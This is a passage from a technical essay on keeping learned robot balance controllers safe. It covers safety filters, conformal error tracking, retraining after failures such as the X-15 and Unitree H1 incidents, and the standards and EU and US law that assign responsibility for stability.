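A predictive filter is useful only if it can find a plan. A shove larger than the designer allowed for may push the robot outside its limits, and then no plan satisfies them, because the first predicted state already violates them. The robot can carry on with its last plan, but that plan starts from a state the robot is no longer in.

*Predictive barrier functions* deal with this by allowing violations but making them as small as possible. At each step, the filter first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve. Then, among the plans that achieve it, the filter finds the one whose command is closest to the policy's. If the robot is within its limits and a safe plan exists, the smallest violation is zero and the filter works as usual.

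For example, suppose the one-line robot should keep its lean within 2, and a shove takes it to 3. Under full braking and without further pushes, the lean falls from 3 to 2.6, 2.12 and then 1.54. The violations are 1, 0.6, 0.12 and 0, a total of 1.72. Counted from each later step onward, the total is 0.72, then 0.12, then zero. Like a Lyapunov function, this total falls at every step until the robot is back within its limits. The policy regains some influence before then. At a lean of 2.12, any command from −1 to −0.544 brings the robot back within 2, so the filter can choose the one closest to the policy's.

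The method guarantees that the robot returns to the permitted set, but not that it returns upright. It works only from states where the motors can still bring the robot back, which for the one-line robot means leans below 5. It is also unsuitable for limits whose violation does immediate damage, as in a collision. The integrator should therefore state which limits the robot may briefly exceed, by how much, and which it may never exceed.

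### When the filter itself is learned

Because reachability works only for a few state variables, engineers often train a neural network to approximate $V$. The network can handle many more variables, but it can be wrong. If it gives a positive value to a state from which the robot can't recover, the filter lets the policy enter that state. Hsu and colleagues write that filters based on such networks have no guarantees. Some methods can provide a probabilistic guarantee, but only if the robot works under conditions drawn from the same distribution as its training environments.

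The robot can instead measure the network's errors while it runs and become more cautious when they grow. One technique for this is *adaptive conformal prediction*. Suppose a network predicts how far the robot will be from its limits after the next command. The filter accepts the command only if the predicted margin is at least $q_t$. After the step, the robot measures the actual margin and sets $e_t = 1$ if the prediction was too optimistic by more than $q_t$, and $e_t = 0$ otherwise. It then updates the required margin:

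$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \varepsilon)$$

Each large error raises the required margin by almost $\eta$, and each step without one lowers it slightly. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \varepsilon + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta\,T}$$

If the network's predictions are never too optimistic by more than $B$ and $q$ starts between 0 and $B$, then $q$ cannot exceed $B + \eta$. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero or below, and the long-run share of large errors is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds for any training data, whether or not the errors are independent.

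This is a useful guarantee, but a weak one for a robot that can fall. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 0.2$. In an hour at 50 steps a second, the prediction may be too optimistic on up to 1,821 of the 180,000 steps. Up to 21 of these errors can occur in a row before the required margin is large enough to stop them. Those 0.42 seconds may be long enough for the robot to reach a state from which it can't recover. A larger $\eta$ shortens the run of errors but makes the filter's behaviour more erratic. The check also covers only one step ahead, so it can miss the more dangerous error of wrongly predicting that the robot will still be able to stop ten steps later.

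A supplier who offers error tracking should therefore report the longest possible run of errors as well as the average. If the robot can't tolerate that many errors in a row, the network shouldn't make the final decision. The network can instead serve as the backup in a guard like Bastani's, which relies on a learned backup only after simulating it. Hsu and colleagues describe versions that include disturbances in the simulation.

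## Retraining after a robot loses stability

Guards, certificates and stable designs all rely on assumptions about the robot, and wear, damage or a new job can make those assumptions false. Teams usually respond by retraining. They detect, log and diagnose a failure, collect data, and then update, test and redeploy the policy. This can make the next version of the policy much better, but it can't help a robot that is losing its balance now.

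### A heavier load

Suppose the one-line robot picks up a load that raises its growth factor from 1.2 to 1.4. Under full braking and the worst push, the next lean is $1.4x - 0.9$, which is no larger than $x$ if $x \le 2.25$. The recoverable set has shrunk to half its old size of 4.5, but the guard still uses the old model and limit.

At a lean of 3, the guard accepts the command $u = 0.8$, because its model predicts a lean of at most $3.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.5$. The real lean becomes $4.2 + 0.8 = 5.0$ even without a push, and the robot is on the point of falling. Blocking the command would not have saved it. Under full braking and without pushes, the lean goes through

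$$3,\ 3.2,\ 3.48,\ 3.87,\ 4.42,\ 5.19$$

It passes both 4.5 and the limit of 5 on the fifth step. At 50 steps a second, that takes a tenth of a second, which is too short for any training run to finish.

The old guard has become useless. It accepts every command the motor can deliver up to a lean of 2.83, but with the heavier load, any lean above 2.5 grows despite full braking. By the time the guard first blocks a command, the robot is certain to fall.

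Retraining the policy with the heavier load does not update the guard's model. The new policy may brake early and seldom need the guard, but if it mistakenly outputs +1 even once at a lean of 2.2, the old guard accepts the command and the lean reaches 4.08. A guard with the right model would allow no command above −0.93. The team should therefore correct the guard first, which for this robot takes one division, $0.9/(1.4-1)$, and no training.

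### Detecting and logging the failure

A team that waits for falls may not notice the load for days. The designer's feedback, $u = -0.7x$, now multiplies each lean by 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the robot still straightens up after small disturbances. The alarm on $\hat w$ may not go off either, because without pushes $\hat w$ is now $0.2x$, which passes the threshold of 0.1 only when the lean exceeds 0.5.

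The robot's logs can reveal the change much sooner. With only the feedback running, the team can estimate the factor by least squares:

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_k x_k\,(x_{k+1} - u_k)}{\sum_k x_k^2}$$

If the pushes are random and independent from step to step, the standard error after $n$ steps is about $\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)/n}$. After about 200 steps, or four seconds, it falls to 0.05, which is small compared with the change of 0.2. To be cautious, the guard could add two standard errors, use a factor of 1.5 and shrink its recoverable set to 1.8 while the team investigates.

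A guard that works well hides policy failures that the team needs to see. Suppose a policy issues one dangerous command an hour and the guard catches all but one in a thousand. A fleet that runs 2,000 hours a week then has about 2,000 interventions and two falls a week. If the team counts only falls, the policy looks far safer than it is. If the guard's model later becomes inaccurate, falls could become up to a thousand times as frequent even if the policy stays the same.

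The log needs to include both the policy's original command and the command that reached the motors. If it included only the second, the guard's corrections would look like the policy's own commands in the training data. The log should also record the load and the versions of the policy, guard and motor gains, because the same command can have different effects under different loads and settings.

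### Diagnosing the cause

The team chooses which component to change based on its diagnosis, which can be hard to get right. In May 2025, a video circulated of a Unitree H1 thrashing while hanging from a frame. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, this happened in a Chinese factory, and the engineers switched the robot off before it hurt anyone. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a YouTube channel's account that the robot was at a public event. The tether at its head might have disturbed its sense of balance, causing it to make violent corrections as if it were falling. New Atlas had no confirmation from Unitree and also considered that someone might have run a program that didn't work as expected. The cause remains unknown.

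A second video, from July 2025, has a more specific explanation. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, describes an H1 that swung from a crane until the apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing the technicians. The robot belonged to REK, which develops remote-controlled fighting robots. Cix Liv, who posted the video, blamed human error, saying the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody has independently verified the clip, and Futurism could not tell whether it was a publicity stunt.

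Liv's explanation is at least plausible. Pushing down with a foot tilts a standing robot's torso, but mostly swings the leg of a hanging one. A policy that has only practised standing has no data on hanging. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) explains that learned controllers are prone to errors in such cases because training optimises them only for the data they have.

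If Liv is right, the best remedy is a start-up check that keeps the policy switched off until the feet carry the robot's weight. A pipeline that treated the incident as another fall might instead train the policy to stay still while hanging. That would leave the robot unprotected the next time someone started it in another unusual position.

Outsiders often can't learn even this much. A newer Unitree humanoid, the H2-X, lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at an event in October 2026. Unitree had not commented when Global Times published *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

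The best-documented accident happened on 15 November 1967, when the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died in the breakup of his X-15, an experimental rocket plane with a controller that adjusted itself in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only flight accident in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive control system.

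According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky), the system, the MH-96, compared the aircraft's rotation with the desired rotation and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. A high gain made the aircraft respond well, but too high a gain made it oscillate. The MH-96 therefore measured its own control signal at the frequencies where oscillations would appear. It lowered the gain if the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise.

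Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with conventional controllers, and NASA found the system highly reliable over the 65 flights of its test programme. But the accident happened on this aircraft's 65th flight. Even if the 64 earlier flights had been independent trials, they would have been compatible with a loss rate of up to 4.6 per cent per flight.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

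| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system, and the telemetry becomes erratic |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells Adams that he is a little high but in good shape |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to drive the control surfaces back and forth between their limits, as fast as they can move |
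| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillations. The system had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. They also blame managers who did not require environmental tests of the experimental equipment, a display that used one instrument in two modes, and a ground crew that had clear signs of trouble but did not abort the mission.

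Dydek and colleagues put more weight on the controller. They simulated an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillations, but not the recovery from the spin. They argue that the sudden change took the aircraft outside the model used to design the controller. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same simulated failure, and they claim that it would have completed every X-15 flight safely. That claim goes too far, because the simulated failure is their guess at what the electrical disturbance did. A better controller also would not have fixed the untested equipment or the confusing display.

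Engineers knew about the X-15's oscillations before the accident. In a retraining pipeline, too, detecting a failure is of little use if nobody has to resolve it before the next release. The fault that upset the X-15's controls also disrupted its telemetry, so a robot should keep an onboard log that doesn't depend on the radio link or on the power supply of whatever is being tested.

### Collecting data without falling

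To learn to recover, a policy needs data from states near failure, which a real robot cannot safely visit without protection. A simulator can supply this data, but only if someone has already modeled the heavier load. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let the real robot explore within a region where they can guarantee recovery.

For example, suppose the operator of the one-line robot knows only that the new factor is at most 1.6. The robot can then recover from any lean up to $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, so it may explore within that region. From a lean of 0.25, even the command +1 cannot take it outside. If the true factor is 1.4 and nobody pushes, the command takes the robot to a lean of 1.35. It then brakes fully and ends the next step at 0.89. The guard calculates a factor of $(0.89+1)/1.35 = 1.4$. An unseen push of 0.1 could have changed this result by $0.1/1.35$, or about 0.07, so the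 factor is at most about 1.47 and the safe region grows to 1.90.

The robot can now lean further, which makes the next measurement more precise. The region grows to 1.97 and then levels off at about 1.98. It doesn't reach the true value of 2.25, because the calculation assumes the worst push every time. Averaging many measurements would bring the estimate closer, but the guarantee would then hold only with a stated probability.

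Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this approach in 2017. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises their method as learning Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction from data and using them to keep exploration safe. Koller and colleagues later combined a Gaussian-process model with predictive control, so that the robot explores only along plans that are safe with high probability. According to Oh and colleagues, such methods generally need a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller. Gaussian processes also scale poorly, which makes these methods hard to use on a humanoid.

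Kang describes a different restriction, which keeps the robot where the existing data are dense. Checking only the next state isn't enough, since a robot can be in a familiar state and moving towards unfamiliar ones too fast to turn back. A *Lyapunov density model* $G$ therefore looks ahead. Training repeats the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}$$

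where $P(s,a)$ is the density of the training data at state $s$ and action $a$, and $f(s,a)$ is the next state. A high value means that the robot will have to pass through sparse data, whatever it does later. The controller may use only actions whose value is below a chosen limit.

In a simulated hopping task, a loose limit let the hopper fall over, a strict one made it stand still, and one in between let it hop to its target. The model is learned and can be wrong where data are sparse, although Kang reports that it outperformed a simple density check in several tasks. The limit conflicts more fundamentally with retraining, because the team wants data that it does not yet have. The team can relax the limit in steps, but needs a backup controller to do so safely. A density model would not have helped the H1 on the crane, because no command could have put its feet back on the floor.

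### What an update can break

Updating a trained network voids its certificate, even if the new policy is better. If the load has also changed, the verifier needs an updated model of the robot as well as the new policy. Otherwise, its proof will apply to the robot with its old load.

An update can also bring back an old failure. Suppose wear halves the effect of some robots' motors, so that $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + 0.5u_k$. The team retrains on logs from these robots, and training finds the ideal policy for them, $u = -2.4x$, which removes a small lean in one step. The team then sends this policy to the whole fleet. On a robot with a new motor, the next lean is $1.2x - 2.4x = -1.2x$. At each step the lean switches sides and grows by a fifth, until the motor reaches its limit and the robot rocks at leans of up to 0.5. The robot never falls, so counting falls would not reveal the problem.

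Any policy $u = -kx$ with $k$ between 0.4 and 2.2 is stable on both kinds of robot. The usual remedy is to keep old data in the training set, but there must be enough of it. Suppose training minimises the average squared lean one step later, and the leans in both sets of logs are similar. If more than about 95 per cent of the data come from worn robots, the best $k$ is still above 2.2. The team should therefore test each condition separately, because a policy can do well on average and still be unstable in the condition with less data.

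Improving a policy can also cause the robot to get stuck when the policy runs behind a safety filter. The robot on the flat floor had a harmless resting point behind the disc, at $(3,0)$. Near that point, the robot's angle around the disc grows at a rate of $3k_1 - k_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the policy's horizontal and vertical gains. With $k_1 = 1$, the resting point stays harmless as $k_2$ rises from 1 to 2.9. At $k_2 = 3.1$, the point attracts every robot that touches the disc within about 18 degrees of it, and higher values widen that range. In tests without the obstacle, each increase looks like an improvement because the robot corrects vertical errors faster.

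### Keeping every update stable

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the policy stabilising throughout training, for robots with known linear dynamics and linear policies. Such a policy is stabilising if it has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Chen and colleagues write this condition, with a small margin, as inequalities $C_i(\theta) \le 0$, where $\theta$ contains the parameters of the policy and the filter.

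An ordinary training step could overshoot these limits. Their method instead chooses a change $\Delta$ in the parameters that improves the objective and keeps the predicted change in each $C_i$ below a limit:

$$\Delta \cdot \nabla C_i(\theta) \;\le\; -\gamma\delta\, C_i(\theta) - \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. If $\delta$ is small enough for the curvature of $C_i$, the new parameters satisfy

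$$C_i(\theta + \Delta) \le (1-\gamma\delta)\,C_i(\theta)$$

For example, if $\gamma\delta = 0.1$ and $C_i = -0.2$, the next value is at most −0.18. Each update can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the margin never reaches zero. This is the idea behind control barrier functions, applied to the policy's parameters instead of the robot's state.

The method estimates the direction of improvement from simulated runs, so the estimate contains errors. These errors affect how good the policy becomes but can't make it unstable, because the inequalities don't depend on them. The team can therefore stop training at any time and still have a stabilising policy. If a heavier load has made the old policy slightly unstable, the same updates can make it stabilising again, as long as the inequalities remain solvable throughout.

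Chen and colleagues train with the filter running and reward the robot for getting close to its target, so training can also remove traps. In one simulation with five elliptical obstacles in a walled area, the initial policy and filter had three resting points that attracted the robot and one that did not. After training, all remaining resting points were unstable, and the robot reached its target from every sampled start.

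The guarantee covers only the policy without the filter, while the evidence that the traps are gone comes from simulated runs of a point moving in a plane. The guarantee also applies only to the dynamics that the team put into the inequalities, so for a fleet with worn and new motors, the team would need inequalities for both. For the one-line robot, this means keeping $k$ between 0.4 and 2.2.

### Training with the guard running

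Many teams worry that a guard will hold back learning. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter, which never changes a safe command, doesn't reduce the performance that training can eventually reach. Their theorem has three parts:

- The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm the team uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter running.
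- If the trained policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

In the proof, the filter is part of the environment, so every command the learner sends has a safe effect. Ordinary training theory applies as long as this combined environment doesn't change over time.

Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. Their best filter worked like Bastani's guard, with a learned backup that had to be able to stop the car safely. It allowed no collisions in five training runs on each task. A filter that relied only on a neural network's estimate allowed some collisions, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the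 unfiltered ones. On the circle, the car with the best filter also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

Under the theorem, a team retraining after a failure can reuse a filter for any number of tasks, but only while the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. A heavier load changes the dynamics, so the theorem supports correcting the guard before training begins. Unlike a humanoid, the car is safe once it stops.

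The trained policy may also be dangerous without its filter. The reward depends on the corrected command, so training doesn't teach the policy to choose safe commands by itself. At a lean of 2.2 and with a factor of 1.4, a correct filter turns every command above −0.93 into −0.93, so the policy can keep outputting +1 there without losing any reward. If someone later removes the filter, or the filter's model becomes wrong, the lean reaches 4.08 in one step. A small penalty for each correction would discourage such commands, but might make the policy more cautious than necessary.

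### Testing and redeploying

A fall used in training is no longer an independent test, because the policy may have learned to handle only that particular case. The team should hold back some falls of each kind and use them to test the policy, guard and motor controller together.

Each release also needs its own evidence. A team that releases a new policy every week and claims at most one failure in 1,000 trials would have to run 3,000 new trials each time. This is a practical reason to use designs such as the Youla-REN, whose stability proof can still hold after retraining.

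Releasing a policy to a few robots first limits the damage from a mistake. If 20 robots run for 100 hours each without a fall, the fall rate is at most about one in 670 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. That may justify a larger release, but not a claim of one fall in 10,000 hours. The robots should install the update while at rest, because switching policies mid-stride can make a robot unstable even if both policies are stable.

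The team also needs a plan for the robots that are still running the old policy. Suppose the heavier load causes one fall every 100 hours and the fleet runs for 2,000 hours a week. If the retraining pipeline takes two weeks, the robots will fall about 40 more times unless the team bans the load in the meantime. If the new policy fails and the team returns to the old one, it has to reinstate the ban.

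### A release checklist

One named person should have the authority to stop a release, in addition to any duties that standards or the law impose. The last column gives the entries for the one-line robot with its heavier load.

| Step | Owner | Condition for going on | One-line robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator | Report falls, alarms and guard interventions; restrict use until the new release | Ban the heavier load |
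| Log | Integrator | Record commands before and after the guard, the load and all versions, on board the robot | Include $\hat w$ at every step |
| Diagnose | Designer | Name the component at fault; supply a new model with an error bound | Factor 1.4, with its measured error |
| Correct the guard | Guard's supplier | Recalculate the recoverable set before anyone collects data or trains | At most 2.25, less a margin for model error |
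| Collect data | Policy's trainers | Explore only where the backup can recover | Leans up to 1.5 at first |
| Update | Policy's trainers | Keep the old conditions in the training data; supply a new certificate or state that there is none | Both loads, and both worn and new motors |
| Test | Integrator, with testers who did not train the policy | Run fresh trials of the complete loop for each condition; search for traps at the guard's limits | Check that small leans die out, as well as counting falls |
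| Redeploy | Integrator | Release the policy, guard and gains as one version, to a few robots first; prepare a way back | Going back restores the load ban |
| Sign off | Named person | Review every known failure that remains unresolved, and accept it in writing or stop the release | Any load above the tested one |

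## Who answers for stability under standards and law

The release checklist divides duties within a project. Outside the project, safety standards specify how reliable a machine's protective parts should be, and the law determines who must assess the robot and who pays if it falls on someone. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but firms rarely ignore them. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification.

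### How engineers rate a safety function

A safety function is something a machine must do to prevent harm, such as stopping when someone opens a gate. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine controls, rates how reliably the control system performs that function. The engineer determines the required performance level, from a to e, from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A 90 kg humanoid that works among people all day could kill someone, and a fall leaves little time to escape, so a function that prevents falls would need level e. If people rarely came near the robot, level d would be enough.

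IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The two scales correspond as follows for functions that operate continuously or often.

| ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

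If a single controller has a dangerous hardware failure once in 100 years (876,000 hours) on average, its failure rate is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives level c. To reach level d, the designer usually adds a second controller or automatic tests that detect a failure before it causes harm. The designer must also consider causes that could disable both controllers at once, such as overheating.

These figures cover only random hardware failures. A software fault is present from the start and causes the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Both standards therefore govern how engineers develop software, from a written specification to tests of each requirement and control of every change. Neural networks fit this process badly. Engineers can review the training code, but they can't trace a parameter's value of 0.31 to a requirement, and retraining changes thousands of parameters at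 once. IEC 61508's tables of software techniques recommend against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

Engineers therefore usually rate the guard and treat the policy as ordinary control software that may fail at any time. For example, Mantis Robotics (2026) reports that all 47 safety functions of its MR-1 robot arm, including sensing nearby objects and adjusting the arm's speed, are certified to level d. Such a rating is useful to an integrator whatever software plans the arm's movements.

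The unrated policy still affects safety, because it determines how often the guard has to act. If the policy issues one dangerous command an hour and the guard misses one in 1,000, the robot falls a thousand times as often as the upper limit for level d allows. To meet that limit, the policy would have to issue no more than one dangerous command every 1,000 hours. The guard's hardware rating doesn't show whether the policy issues dangerous commands too often, or whether the guard's model is still accurate.

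### When balance is the safety function

An industrial arm can usually be made safe by stopping it, but a humanoid needs a fallback that keeps it balanced or brings it down in a controlled way. The balance sensors, computer, battery and leg motors are then part of the safety function, and their failures count towards that function's rating.

Suppose a robot has twelve leg joints, each with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and falls if any one of them fails. Together they fail at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets only level a. To reach level d, each joint would have to fail less than once in 12 million hours, even before the engineer counts the sensors, computer and battery. A fallback that still works with one failed joint would relax this requirement, but the supplier would have to show that it works. If the fallback is a neural network, the supplier also faces the difficulty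 of rating learned software.

Testing can't easily replace the rating. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot falls less than once in a million hours takes 3 million hours without a fall. A fleet as large as Spot's would need about 29 years to log those hours, and its policy couldn't change during that time. Even if Agility Robotics' robots had never fallen in their 65,000 hours, this would only show, with the same confidence, that they fall less than 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The levels were meant for hardware failures, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. A maker also can't discount falls that happen when nobody is nearby, because the choice of level already accounts for people's exposure.

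Some makers avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robots' arms on a wheeled base that also holds the heavy battery. Nvidia has announced a safety system that stops a humanoid when sensor data indicate a hazard. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint republished, that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. This is weak evidence of safety, since the machines are only starting to enter workplaces.

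### What the standards for robots cover

Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, is for the robot's maker, who must design the robot and its built-in safety functions and tell the buyer how to use them. Part 2 is for the integrator, who combines the robot with tools, workpieces and safeguards and must assess the risks of the complete application. This division fits the technical division of responsibility well, but neither part creates a separate role for someone who retrains the policy.

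Part 1 now also covers cybersecurity. When the testing company SGS assessed a robot against these requirements, it checked how the robot authenticates users, protects its configuration and installs software updates. Such checks can prevent a stranger from loading a new policy, but they do not show whether an authorised policy is stable.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only influences one, and from AI that is kept separate enough to have no effect. A walking policy behind a guard influences the safety function because its mistakes determine how often the guard must act. If the robot relies on the same policy to stay upright around people, the policy performs the safety function. The report also classifies AI technology by how far engineers can assess it with existing safety standards.

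TR 5469 contains no requirements that a supplier could certify against. ISO and IEC planned to provide them in a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A buyer who cites TS 22440 in a contract should name the exact edition or draft.

Neither of these documents deals specifically with robots that may fall over. The proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1 (in the copy published by MTA, a British manufacturing association), describes the gap in existing standards. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

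ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ZDNet Korea, ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, and publication is planned for about May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so its requirements may still change considerably. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version is also planned.

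The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. It also covers only the robot itself, and a planned second part will deal with integration. Integrators may therefore have to wait for their own requirements even after Part 1 appears.

Research on standards is also limited. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) found in a review of 121 studies that most concerned physical safety, fewer dealt with standards, and safety standards had lagged behind the technology.

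### EU machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Both laws require that machinery be stable enough not to overturn or fall during use and that a power failure not create a dangerous situation. These requirements are easier to apply to a lathe than to a humanoid. For example, if a machine's shape doesn't make it stable enough, the law requires a suitable way to anchor it.

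The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) makes the manufacturer solely responsible for the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover planned software updates, any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour and all interactions between its components, so testing the policy and the guard only separately would not be enough.

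A software guard that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if its supplier sells it independently, and the supplier then has its own duties as a manufacturer. If the component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess it. The same applies when a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine.

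A network that continues to learn on the robot is clearly "self-evolving", but it is unclear whether the term includes a network that the maker trains before sale and then freezes. The frozen network's behaviour does not evolve, but machine learning produced it and the next update may replace it. It is also unclear whether a frozen walking policy ensures a safety function simply by keeping the robot upright. No court has decided these questions, because the regulation doesn't yet apply.

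*The new machinery regulation is published*, an article from CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, explains that self-evolving machines must also store data whenever safety software makes a decision. This supports logging both the policy's command and the guard's correction as evidence.

Someone who changes a machine after its sale can take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the change is a *substantial modification*, which has to meet three conditions:

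- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires significant new protective measures.

The change can be purely digital, and the definition expressly includes changes that require new measures to keep the machine stable. Fine-tuning a policy can therefore qualify, but only if it meets all three conditions. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment before the robot goes back into use. Repairs and maintenance that leave the machine compliant do not count.

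Manufacturers have to meet these requirements without waiting for ISO 25785-1. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to reduce their liability risk.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act sets duties for suppliers of high-risk AI systems. Until July 2026, these duties were due to apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a group of products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

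Under the AI Act, an AI system in machinery is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger people. A humanoid's walking policy fits the latter description well, so it appears to be a safety component. Whether it is high-risk may still depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", because that term determines whether an outside assessment is required.

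The Omnibus also strengthened Article 25 of the AI Act, which divides duties along the supply chain. Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can become its provider, which makes them responsible for the system under the Act. The original provider must then give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, except for most free and open-source components.

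These duties would be very useful to an operator who wants to fine-tune a walking policy. But Article 25 no longer applies directly to machinery, and it is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. The list includes risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Unless the Commission goes beyond this list, the operator should secure the information about failure modes by contract.

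### Product liability

Machinery rules mostly apply before an accident, while product liability determines who compensates the victim afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must adapt their national laws by that date. The old rules still apply to a robot sold in November 2026, even if it falls and injures someone in 2028.

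The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, and it makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If proving either is excessively difficult, a court may accept that it is likely, as EUbusiness explains. This could matter a great deal when the evidence lies in a neural network and a company's private logs.

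heise online's *Software providers beware* points out that the maker of defective integrated software is liable alongside the maker of the final product. A guard's supplier is therefore within reach of a claim even if it never dealt with the victim. It has a defence if the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions.

The robot remains within the maker's control as long as the maker can update its software, which makes it harder for the maker to argue that its responsibility ended at the sale. Another firm's update is also within the maker's control if the maker authorises it. Merely making it technically possible to install outside software does not count as consent.

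Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then sells it can be liable as its manufacturer. Free software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a robot maker that builds such software into a commercial product, for example a downloaded walking policy, can be liable for the software's defects and can't pass that responsibility back to the volunteers who developed it.

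### The United States and China

The United States has no comparable federal law on learned controllers in machinery. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious injury, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can penalise those who don't. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but lawyers may use it as evidence of what a careful company should have done.

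An injured American worker usually receives workers' compensation and in return cannot sue the employer for negligence. The worker can still sue the robot's maker or the guard's supplier under state product liability law. A maker may argue in its defence that the employer altered the robot after the sale. States treat this defence differently, and courts have not settled when software on its own counts as a product.

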